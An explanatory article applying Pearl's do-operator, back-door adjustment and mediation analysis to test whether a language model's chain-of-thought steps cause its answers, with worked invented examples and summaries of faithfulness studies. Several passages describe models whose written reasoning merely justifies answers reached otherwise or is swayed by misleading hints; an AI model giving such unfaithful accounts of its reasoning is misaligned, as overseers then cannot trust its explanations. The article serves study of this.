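# Conditioning and intervening: using Pearl's do-operator to test explanations of model behaviour

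## What it means to set a variable instead of observing it

The do-operator is mathematical notation for setting a variable to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1990s as part of a general theory of cause and effect, which epidemiologists and social scientists have since adopted. The theory also suits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model given a multiple-choice question will often write out some reasoning before it answers, say, B. A reader might explain that answer by pointing to step 3 of the reasoning. A causal audit tests whether step 3 produced the answer or only accompanied it.

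A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and a step is one sentence or numbered item of that text. Language models produce text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prefix, which is all the text in the model's context so far, including the question, any instructions, and whatever the model has already written. A step can therefore affect everything that comes after it, but it may not, because the question is also in the prefix and the computation that picks the answer can draw on the question directly. For example, the network's internal state may already favour B before the model writes any reasoning. The model could then write a step that leads to B and answer B, even though deleting the step would not change the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the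 output.

If step 3 and answer B appear together in many transcripts, the step may cause the answer, or something about the question may cause both. The transcripts alone will not settle which. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the example of ice cream sales and crime, which can rise and fall together. Common sense suggests that banning ice cream would do little to reduce crime, and that hot weather probably drives both. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

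Statisticians have a standard notation for what the transcripts show. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x, and conditioning means restricting attention to those cases. The notation has no way to express the probability of Y if someone made X equal x. Pearl's survey article *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) illustrates the difference with symptoms and diseases. Knowing exactly how often a symptom and a disease occur together is not enough to determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. That depends on which of the two causes the other, which probabilities alone do not show.

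### Structural causal models

What setting a variable amounts to depends on how the variables normally get their values, so the theory starts with a description of that. A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, has four parts. There is a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model, and a set of variables V that the model accounts for. Each member of V has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents, and from its own background variables:

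vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The last part is a probability distribution over the background variables U, also called noise terms. This distribution is the source of the randomness. In the simplest case, which is the one that matters here, the noise terms are independent of one another.

Suppose a language model answers mathematics questions and sometimes writes a checking step, such as substituting its result back into the original equation. Let D be the difficulty of the question (easy or hard), let S be 1 if the model writes the checking step and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct. A structural causal model has three equations: D ← U₁, S ← g(D, U₂), and Y ← h(D, S, U₃). Difficulty affects whether the model checks, and both difficulty and checking affect whether its answer is correct. The U terms are noise. Part of this noise is literal randomness, because the software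 that runs a language model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities the network computes, so the same question can get a checking step on one run and none on the next.

The causal graph of the model is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here D → S, D → Y and S → Y. As Pearl points out in his 2009 survey, a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, of whatever strength. The independence of the noise terms is also a claim, that nothing outside the diagram affects two of the variables at once. An auditor who suspects that something does has to add it to the diagram as a variable.

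The left-pointing arrow in the equations matters because ordinary algebra discards the information it carries. The *Epilogue* to Pearl's *Causality* (2009) demonstrates this with a multiplier and an adder wired in series, Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. If someone holds Y at 0, the multiplier no longer controls Y, so Y = 0 replaces the multiplier's equation and Z becomes 1. The original pair can be rearranged into X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which has the same solutions. But the equation with Y on its left-hand side is now Y = Z − 1, and replacing it with Y = 0 gives X = 0 and leaves Z free to take any value. The two pairs therefore describe the same undisturbed circuit but give different results when someone sets Y.

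For an intervention to have a definite result, it must also be possible to change one equation while the others stay the same, a property economists call autonomy. A circuit more or less has this property, since replacing one gate leaves the rest alone, but an economy may not. Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of *Causality*, discusses a government that fixes a price, which ought to replace only the equation for how manufacturers set prices. But consumers who expect shortages may start to hoard, which changes the demand equation too.

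### The do-operator

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes only the arrows into X. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model.

For the invented language model, do(S = 1) replaces S ← g(D, U₂) with S ← 1, so every question, easy or hard, gets a checking step. This removes the arrow D → S, because difficulty no longer affects whether the step appears. The questions' difficulty doesn't change, and the arrows D → Y and S → Y remain.

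*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* illustrates the contrast with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Turning the sprinkler on supports neither inference, because its state then depends on that person's decision and not on the season. The pavement gets wet in both cases, but only seeing the sprinkler on gives evidence about its causes, such as the season, and about their other effects, such as rain.

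In the same chapter, Pearl argues that a falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't explain it, because the prediction fails once someone artificially controls the pressure around the barometer. An explanation of a model's answer should pass a similar test. If step 3 is why the model answered B, then setting step 3 to something else should affect the answer.

A randomised experiment is the familiar way to carry out do(X = x). Patients who choose their own treatment do so partly because of their income, diet and age, which may also affect recovery. In a randomised trial, a coin toss assigns the treatment. The *Epilogue* describes this as cutting the link between background and treatment and attaching the treatment to the coin, which is unrelated to anything about the patient. Comparing recovery in the two groups then gives the difference between P(Y | do(X = 1)) and P(Y | do(X = 0)).

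Much of this is older than Pearl's notation. The geneticist Sewall Wright was combining equations with arrow diagrams in 1921. The economists Trygve Haavelmo (1943) and Herbert Simon (1953) treated structural equations as separate mechanisms that an intervention could alter. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed that an intervention "wipes out" an equation, which is essentially the do-operator. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), published in the statistics journal *Biometrika*, acknowledges all of this work and also credits Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines with the first graphical account of manipulation, from 1993. Pearl extended the older work, which mostly assumed linear relationships, to functions of any form, and added graphical tests for whether observational data are enough to determine the effect of an intervention. The 1995 paper writes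 set(x), or x with a check mark over it, for what later texts write as do(x).

### From observed data to the effect of an intervention

Suppose nobody can run the experiment and all there is to work with is a log of what happened. Sometimes the log is enough. In a causal graph without loops and with independent noise terms, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. For the invented language model:

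P(d, s, y) = P(d) P(s | d) P(y | d, s)

An intervention on S replaces the mechanism behind the middle factor and touches nothing else. So the middle factor drops out, and the value that the intervention chose goes into the rest:

P(d, y | do(S = s)) = P(d) P(y | d, s)

In general, for variables V₁ to Vₙ, the truncated factorisation is

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every Vᵢ outside X

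for all values v₁ to vₙ that agree with X = x, and zero for the rest. Every factor on the right is an ordinary conditional probability, the kind that an analyst can estimate from a log. Other researchers reached the same result by other routes, among them the epidemiologist James Robins in 1986. The assumptions do a great deal of work here. The surviving factors keep their old values only because of autonomy, and the split into factors is correct only if the graph is.

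Adding up over the values of D leaves the probability of a correct answer under the intervention. This is a case of the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here Z is the variable, or set of variables, that the analyst adjusts for. It helps to put the formula for plain conditioning beside it:

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Conditioning on X = x weights each value of Z by its probability among cases where X = x. The back-door formula uses its probability in the whole population instead, because setting X to x doesn't change the distribution of Z.

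The formula does not hold for every Z, but it holds when Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion, which an analyst can check on the graph. First, Z must contain no descendants of X, which are the variables that X affects directly or through other variables. Second, Z must block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. These paths can make X and Y correlate even if X has no effect on Y. The example has one back-door path, S ← D → Y, and holding D fixed blocks it.

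Including a variable in Z blocks a path if the variable is a common cause on that path or an intermediate step in a chain. A path on which two arrows point into the same variable, a common effect, is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable opens it. The opening chapter of *Causality* gives the example of a graduate school that admits applicants with either high grades or unusual musical talent. The two may be unrelated in the population, but they correlate negatively among the school's students, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent. An analyst who adjusts for every variable in the log, assuming that more control is always safer, can create a similar correlation where there was none.

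The rule against adjusting for descendants prevents a different mistake. Suppose the checking step helps because it sometimes leads the model to revise its working, and the log records whether it did. Adjusting for revision would mean comparing checked and unchecked runs with the same revision history, and that comparison would miss most of the benefit of checking.

The data must also include each value of X at each value of Z. If the language model checked every hard question, the log would contain no unchecked hard questions, and we couldn't compute the formula, which uses the accuracy on those questions.

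When X and Y have no back-door path, Z can be empty and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), which is why a randomised experiment needs no adjustment. If Z fails the criterion, the effect may still be recoverable by other means, such as the front-door formula or the rules of the do-calculus, both in the 1995 paper.

### A checking step that looks harmful

Half of the questions are hard. The model writes the checking step on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones. Its accuracy on easy questions is 0.95 with the step and 0.90 without it; on hard questions, it is 0.50 with the step and 0.40 without it. For a log of 1,000 questions, these rates give the following results:

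| Difficulty | Checking step | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Written | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Easy | Not written | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Hard | Written | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Hard | Not written | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |

An analyst who conditions on the step pools the rows. The model wrote the step on 500 questions and got 95 + 200 = 295 right, an accuracy of 0.59. It left the step out on the other 500 and got 360 + 40 = 400 right, or 0.80. Checking appears to lower accuracy by 21 percentage points.

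For the intervention, difficulty keeps its population weights of one half each:

P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.725

P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65

Checking raises accuracy by 7.5 points, the average of the 5 points it adds on easy questions and the 10 it adds on hard ones. The observed difference has the opposite sign because 80% of the checked questions are hard, against 20% of the unchecked ones, and difficulty lowers accuracy far more than checking raises it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

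The model currently answers 695 questions in 1,000 correctly. If a developer mistook the difference between 0.59 and 0.80 for the effect of the checking step and suppressed the step, that number would fall to 650. Forcing the step every time would raise it to 725.

Pearl's 1995 paper opens with a similar problem in farming, which he credits to the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate their soil to control eelworms and so raise oat yields, but they insist on choosing which plots to treat, and they choose partly by how bad the eelworms were last year. The treated plots are therefore likely to differ from the untreated ones before fumigation, and collecting data from more plots doesn't remove this bias. Similarly, if a language model writes checking steps when a question looks hard, the questions that get checking steps are likely to differ from those that don't.

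The adjustment in the example worked because the log recorded difficulty. If the log had recorded only whether the checking step appeared and whether the answer was correct, a second language model with a different causal structure could have produced the same log. This second model writes the step on a random half of questions, regardless of difficulty, and checking derails it, so it scores 0.59 with the step and 0.80 without. Forcing the step would raise the first model's accuracy and lower the second's. The standard way to prove that an effect is not identifiable is to construct two causal models like these, which satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same observed data but differ in the effect.

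Recording difficulty solves the problem only if difficulty is the sole confounder. Ambiguous wording, for example, might both prompt the model to check and make it more likely to err, at every level of difficulty. The adjusted figures would then understate how much checking improves accuracy, and no one could tell from the table. In a comment printed alongside Pearl's paper in *Biometrika*, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth observed that doubt about whether there are other confounders makes epidemiologists cautious about calling a risk factor a cause, and they thought the caution wise. Pearl concedes in the paper that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the graph. But he argues that any causal conclusion from such data rests on assumptions of this sort, and that a diagram at least lets other people see and dispute them.

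Someone auditing a language model often has a better option than an epidemiologist does. The auditor can take a question, insert or omit the checking step, and run the model again. This carries out do(S = s) directly, so the auditor doesn't need to list everything that might have led the model to check. It still relies on autonomy, because an inserted step must affect the rest of the text as the model's own step would have.

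### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues match these to seeing, doing and imagining. Their example of an intervention question is "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?", and their example of a counterfactual question is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

At the level of association, we can ask how often the invented language model's answer is correct among the runs in which it wrote a checking step. The figure is 0.59. At the level of intervention, we can ask how often the answer would be correct if every run contained the step, and the figure is 0.725. A counterfactual question is about a particular run. If the model checked its work and got the answer right, would it have got it right without checking? None of the numbers so far answers that. *A Distributional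 Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the difference between the last two levels as one of direction in time, with interventional questions typically looking ahead to what an action would do and counterfactual ones looking back at an event that has already happened.

The claim "The model answered B because of step 3" is about one past run, so on its plainest reading it belongs to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, counterfactuals. Even a perfect experiment can fail to settle such a claim. For example, if accuracy on hard questions is 0.50 with checking and 0.40 without, checking could have corrected one answer in ten and spoiled none, or corrected five in ten and spoiled four.

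Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the results of experiments, and experimental data do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Someone who knew all the functions and the distribution of the noise could compute all of these, but in most practical settings nobody does, and the usual substitute is partial knowledge in the form of a causal graph. Language models are unusual because a developer has every weight and can rerun a computation exactly. Even so, nobody can read an equation containing "difficulty" and "checking step" off billions of weights, so someone has to choose those variables and draw the arrows between them.

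## Turning an explanation into a causal graph

The explanation "The model answered B because of step 3" includes a cause and an effect, but it leaves out most of what we need to run an experiment. Suppose the question is how much twelve pens cost if a pack of three costs £2, and the options are A (£6), B (£8) and C (£9). The model writes three steps and then answers B: (1) twelve pens make four packs, (2) each pack costs £2, and (3) four packs cost £8.

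To test the explanation, an auditor first names the parts of the transcript. Let Q be the question and any instructions, C the first two steps, S the third step and Y the answer. Any part can affect any later part, so the causal graph starts with six arrows (Q → C, Q → S, Q → Y, C → S, C → Y and S → Y). The explanation is a claim about S → Y.

The auditor then chooses a replacement for the step. Call the original s, and let s′ be "four packs cost £6". The explanation predicts that B becomes less likely:

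P(Y = B | q, c, do(S = s′)) < P(Y = B | q, c, do(S = s))

It also predicts that A will gain what B loses, since A is the option for £6. If the network had already computed £8 while processing the question, and bases its answer on that result, it should still choose B after the edit.

The word "because" does not specify s′, and the result can depend on which s′ the auditor chooses. If the auditor deletes step 3, the model may do the multiplication in its next sentence and still answer B. Even then, the answer can depend on what step 3 contains when it is present, so an auditor who reports that the step mattered should also report what replaced it.

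### Four possible structures

An auditor can also treat the whole chain of thought as one variable. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did this with three variables: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The instruction covers the task description, any worked examples and the phrasing. The underlying question stays the same throughout each experiment. They distinguish four structures by which arrows point into the answer:

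| Structure | Arrows | Change the reasoning, keep the instruction | Change the instruction, keep the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Instruction → reasoning → answer | Answer changes | No change |
| Common cause | Instruction → reasoning, instruction → answer | No change | Answer changes |
| Full connection | All three | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Isolation | None into the answer | No change | No change |

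Bao and colleagues regard the chain as the ideal, because the answer then follows from the reasoning and irrelevant wording can't affect it except through the reasoning. Under a common cause, the reasoning is a justification for an answer the model reached some other way. Full connection is a mixture of the two. Isolation is possible because the question never varies, so the model may have memorised the answer or may be guessing.

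They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier, on six arithmetic, word-problem and logic tasks. To change the reasoning, they supplied correct steps or corrupted the model's own. They corrupted mathematical working by inserting random digits, and logical arguments by negating the last third of the statements. To change the instruction, they had GPT-4 rewrite it for another role, such as a chef or a detective, or they added a hint that a wrong answer was correct. They drew an arrow in the graph if accuracy changed significantly (p < 0.01) on McNemar's test, which compares right and wrong answers to the same questions before and after a change.

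GPT-3.5's results fit a chain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a common cause on six-digit addition. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 0.742 with its own reasoning, 0.018 with corrupted reasoning and 1.000 with correct reasoning, while a misleading hint made no real difference (0.746). On addition, corrupting the reasoning only lowered accuracy from 0.782 to 0.764, and correct reasoning didn't help. But the misleading hint cut accuracy to 0.228, even though the reasoning in the prefix stayed the same. Other results also support a common cause on addition. GPT-3.5 wrote faulty working and then gave the right sum on 65% of the problems, and it scored 0.962 when the researchers asked for the sum without any working.

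Across the 24 combinations of model and task, Bao and colleagues found ten full connections, five common causes, five isolations and only four chains. They caution that the labels depend on statistical significance and that real behaviour is always a mixture of these types to some degree.

The caution is warranted, because the labels depend heavily on sample size. A 1.7-point drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy after a misleading hint counted as an effect on a logic task with 600 questions, but a 4.9-point drop in GPT-4's accuracy after corrupted reasoning did not count as one on another logic task with 204 questions. Llama 2 7B got only about one multiplication problem in 500 right, so harmful edits could barely lower its accuracy, and its "isolation" label on that task is weak evidence of how it uses corrupted reasoning.

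The labels also depend on which edits the researchers try. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, correct reasoning raised accuracy significantly, from 0.948 to 1.000, while corrupted reasoning lowered it by an insignificant 1.6 points. Bao and colleagues called this a chain. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists the same accuracies for corrupted reasoning and misleading hints but calls the structure isolation, because it counts only harmful edits. The earlier label seems better on this point. An arrow from reasoning to answer means some change to the reasoning would change the answer, so a single effective edit establishes it, and a series of ineffective edits can't rule it out because the next one might work. Bao and colleagues had themselves tried negating statements at the beginning and middle of the logical arguments, saw no significant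 effect, and settled on negating statements at the end.

Fu and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which think at length before presenting a solution. They found chains in 19 of 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 9 of 30 for ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, had chains on five of six tasks each. Three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had chains on three tasks each. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, also had chains on three, which suggests that the reinforcement learning mattered more than the thinking stage.

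In some of these tests, the thinking had little direct effect on accuracy. Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's thinking on multiplication problems lowered accuracy from 0.990 to 0.988, whereas corrupting the written solution lowered it to 0.652. But the solution stayed fixed while the thinking changed, so the thinking could still have affected accuracy indirectly, by shaping the solution.

None of these experiments changes the facts of the problem, but *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes one that does. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, appended reasoning from another decision where the model had chosen a different action, and made the model choose immediately. Over 396 such pairs, the action that matched the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they transplanted, and the action that matched the prompt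 got 0.13 to 0.17. With most of the reasoning in place, the action that matched the reasoning got 0.67 in the mismatched pairs, compared with 0.97 in control pairs where the prompt and reasoning agreed. This difference shows that either the prompt or the mismatch itself also affected the choice. Of the four structures, full connection is the closest match, with most of the influence coming from the reasoning.

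### When observing and setting agree

In an ordinary log, whatever led the model to write a step may also have led it to the answer. An analyst can rule this out for a language model by holding the entire prefix fixed.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) represents a language model's text generation as a structural causal model. A sampler picks each token using a noise term and the probabilities that the network computes from the prefix. The noise terms are independent of one another and of the prompt.

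Now let c be everything the model has written up to some point after question q. Whatever comes next is a function of q, c and the noise terms still to come:

y = F(q, c, u_later)

Take first the runs in which the model happened to write c. The fact that it did so is evidence about the noise terms it has already used, but the later ones are independent of those, so their distribution is the same as ever:

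P(y | q, c) = P(F(q, c, U_later) = y)

Now suppose that an auditor inserts c. This replaces whatever process would have written the text and leaves both F and the later noise alone:

P(y | q, do(c)) = P(F(q, c, U_later) = y)

The right-hand sides are identical, so P(y | q, c) = P(y | q, do(c)). The second rule of Pearl's do-calculus, as restated in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), gives the general condition. Setting a variable can replace observing it when everything else the analyst has set or observed leaves no back-door path open. Here the back-door path runs through the question, so holding the question fixed closes it.

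The same argument applies to a single step. If c is all the text before step 3, then P(y | q, c, s) = P(y | q, c, do(s)), so we could in principle use a log to answer the question about the pens. In practice, the log would need many runs with the same first two steps, word for word, some continuing with s and some with s′. It might contain no runs with s′, since many samplers exclude improbable tokens. Inserting the step and running the model from there avoids both problems.

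The equality describes probabilities over fresh runs, but an explanation of one answer is about a run that has already happened. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue, it may write something unrelated, because the sampler draws new noise. Finding out what the model would have written in the original run requires reusing that run's noise.

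One method stores the state of the random number generator so that it can reproduce the noise. The sampler adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same construction but infers the noise afterwards from the text. The construction matters because samplers with identical probabilities can still produce different counterfactual outcomes. With this one, if the model picked token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, and an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the model still picks A. That seems reasonable, but it depends on the sampler, and the probabilities alone don't imply it.

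### Where they come apart

The equality fails once the analyst holds less than the full prefix fixed. Pooling transcripts from different questions is one way to do this, and it is why the checking step looked harmful when it actually helped. Leaving out earlier steps has the same effect within a single question. If the log records step 3 but not the text c before it, then conditioning on the step gives

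P(y | q, s) = sum over c of P(y | q, c, s) P(c | q, s)

while setting it gives

P(y | q, do(s)) = sum over c of P(y | q, c, s) P(c | q)

A good step 1 may make both a good step 3 and a correct answer more likely. If so, using the first formula attributes some of step 1's effect to step 3. This can also happen if a company withholds part of a model's reasoning, because the visible transcript then omits part of the prefix.

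Selecting transcripts by what the model wrote later causes a different problem. Suppose that step 3 appears in half of all runs and answer B in half, independently, and that the model signs off confidently whenever a run has at least one of the two. An analyst who keeps only the confident transcripts will find that the model answered B in every run without step 3, but in only half of the runs with it. Step 3 seems to steer the model away from B, although it has no effect on the answer. The correlation appears because step 3 and answer B both cause the confident sign-off, and the analyst selected on that sign-off.

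Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, produced this kind of correlation with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it complete one sentence about going to the gym or for a run and another about whether a marathon time would improve, using separate prompts so that neither could affect the other. GPT-2 then completed a sentence about the weather from a prompt that contained both. In 1,000 samples, the correlation between exercise and marathon time became stronger once they conditioned on the weather. When the weather sentence came first and fed into the other two, conditioning on it weakened the correlation.

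Activations, the internal numerical states a network computes while it processes text, need separate treatment. With the full prefix fixed, an activation normally has only one possible value, so conditioning on it adds nothing, and the analyst can't learn from logs what a different value would have done. If the analyst pools different prefixes, the activation varies, but the text that produced it also affects the answer by other routes. A pattern of activations that predicts B before the model has written any reasoning might drive the answer, or it might be a by-product of the question that doesn't affect the answer, and the analyst has to overwrite the pattern to find out which.

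### When a model's own choice counts as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another way conditioning and intervening differ, which affects the model's own predictions. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

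As a prediction about the expert, "whichever box gets opened will contain the prize" is correct. The trouble begins when the model chooses a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks either box with probability 1/2. Say that it picks box 1. If θ is the location of the prize and the model conditions on its own choice, as it would on the expert's, then

P(prize | box 1) = sum over θ of P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

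The model is now certain of a prize, and it would have been equally certain had it picked box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the location keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = sum over θ of P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. The hidden location is a confounder. It determined the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's. If the model can see the location, the two calculations agree.

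The error can also compound. In a simulation with five slot machines, the expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. A model that conditioned on its own past choices tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a machine that wasn't the best. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it tried more machines and favoured the best one by the end of each run.

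Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models. People who write text know things they don't state, such as their intentions, and a model trained on that text learns to infer these things from the words. Words the model wrote itself are not evidence about any such person, but the model may still treat them as evidence. The difference this makes is small when the rest of the context makes the hidden information clear, but can be large when the context is ambiguous. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can remove the problem if an expert demonstrates the right action after each of the model's own choices.

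This is consistent with the equality for a fixed prefix because the two results are about different systems. The equality describes the running network, which computes the same probabilities from the same prefix whoever wrote it. The self-delusion argument is about the people who wrote the training text, whose knowledge influenced both their earlier and later words. A network trained to predict their text learns how they tended to continue a given passage, and it applies this to every prefix, including passages it wrote or an auditor inserted.

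This implies a problem for audits, although Ortega and colleagues did not test it. An auditor who changes £8 to £6 in step 3 does intervene on the network. But in human writing, an error like that suggests a careless author or a trick question, and the network may continue accordingly. The answer could then change even if the model doesn't use £6 as the total. The experiment measures the effect of the inserted sentence, including anything it implies about the situation, whereas the explanation was about the number.

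How much this matters in practice has to be tested, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with text the model generated itself. As a check, the auditor could insert an equally obvious mistake that has no bearing on the total, such as a wrong sum about pencils that the question doesn't ask about. If the model switches to A after the £6 edit but stays with B after the pencil mistake, the number is more likely to have caused the switch. If both edits disrupt the answer to a similar degree, the auditor knows that the model is sensitive to obvious mistakes, but not whether it used step 3.

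## Choosing which effect to measure

"Does this step matter?" can mean several things, and a step can matter a lot in one sense but hardly at all in another. In the pens example, suppose S is now step 1, and an auditor changes it from "twelve pens make four packs" to "twelve pens make three packs". The auditor must then decide what to do with the next two steps, which give the price of a pack and the total of £8.

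One option is to delete them and let the model continue from the edit. It will probably write that three packs cost £6 and answer A. The resulting change in the probability of B is the total effect of the edit:

P(Y = B | q, do(S = s)) − P(Y = B | q, do(S = s′))

The auditor could instead keep the later steps word for word and ask only for the answer. The model then has "four packs cost £8" in its context just before it answers, so it will probably still choose B. If L stands for the later steps and l for their original text, this comparison gives the controlled direct effect:

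P(Y = B | q, do(S = s, L = l)) − P(Y = B | q, do(S = s′, L = l))

The total effect tests whether the model would have answered differently if it had written something else at step 1. The controlled direct effect tests the narrower claim that the answer draws on step 1 directly, not just through the steps that followed from it. Step 1 can therefore determine everything after it and still have a controlled direct effect of zero. The earlier DeepSeek-R1 experiment measured a controlled direct effect. It held the written solution fixed, and corrupting the thinking barely affected accuracy on multiplication.

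Holding text fixed can also introduce a contradiction. In the edited prefix, twelve pens now make three packs, but the next step gives the price of four packs, and the model may react to this inconsistency.

The total effect of a step depends on what you compare the step with. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and estimated how much each kind of sentence changed the chance that it would say yes. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. They measured this effect against whatever the model would otherwise have written there. Replacing the sentence with "Therefore, the answer is yes" might well have had a large effect.

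### Natural direct and indirect effects

Many audits start from something in the prompt, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. The hint may influence the answer through the reasoning, or directly, without changing the reasoning. Holding the reasoning fixed blocks the first route. But holding any variable fixed can't block the second, because a direct route has no intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl concludes that the controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart.

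His solution is to give the mediator the value it would have had under the other condition. Let H be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer. Write R₁ for the reasoning that the model produces with the hint and R₀ for the reasoning that it produces without it. Y(1, R₀) is then the answer when the prompt contains the hint but the reasoning is what the model would have written without it. Using E for the average, the definitions are:

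Total effect = E[Y(1, R₁)] − E[Y(0, R₀)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, R₀)] − E[Y(0, R₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, R₁)] − E[Y(0, R₀)]

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined the direct effect this way in 1992. They called it "pure", and Pearl adopted their definition but renamed the effect "natural".

Suppose that an auditor runs all four combinations and gets these invented results:

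| Prompt | Reasoning | Runs with the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 20% |
| Hint | Written with the hint | 60% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 45% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |

The total effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The natural indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, and the natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. These add up to 0.35, and the remaining 0.05 is an interaction. The hint and the reasoning it produces raise the rate more together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, the model may be more likely to accept a slightly strained argument for an answer when the prompt also recommends that answer.

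In a linear system, the interaction is zero, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a nonlinear system, the interaction can account for the entire total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Treating this patient while withholding aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though treatment cures the patient.

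Some texts avoid the remainder by measuring the indirect effect with the treatment switched on. Course notes from the University of Washington define it as E[Y(1, R₁)] − E[Y(1, R₀)], in the notation used here. For the hint, that is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and adding the direct effect of 0.10 gives the total effect of 0.40. Under this definition, the share of the hint's effect that passes through the reasoning is 75% rather than 62.5%, even though the model is the same. An auditor who reports such a share should state which definition they used or report all four rates.

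### Why a language model is easier to test than a patient

The last two rows of the table combine one condition's prompt with the other condition's reasoning. In medicine, this is like treating a patient while holding their aspirin intake at whatever it would have been without treatment. As Pearl explains, following Robins and Greenland, we would have to leave the patient untreated to find that intake, then go back and treat the same patient. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't solve this problem.

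With a language model, the auditor can run the hint-free prompt, save the reasoning, paste it after the hinted prompt and ask for an answer. The first run leaves no trace in the network, so the second starts from the same state. For a given question, the rate in a mixed case is

P(Y(h, R_h′) = 1) = sum over r of P(Y = 1 | h, r) P(r | h′)

where h is the prompt that the model answers from and h′ is the prompt that produced the reasoning. The auditor can sample from both factors. This matches a description in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which doesn't refer to individual patients at all: the treatment changes while the mediator still arises at random from its baseline distribution.

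The formula assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome. This is doubtful for patients, since people with worse symptoms may take more aspirin and also recover more slowly. It holds for a language model once the auditor fixes the question, because the sampler's noise terms are independent. The auditor should average over questions last, because pasting reasoning from one question into another would give mixed rates that measure something else.

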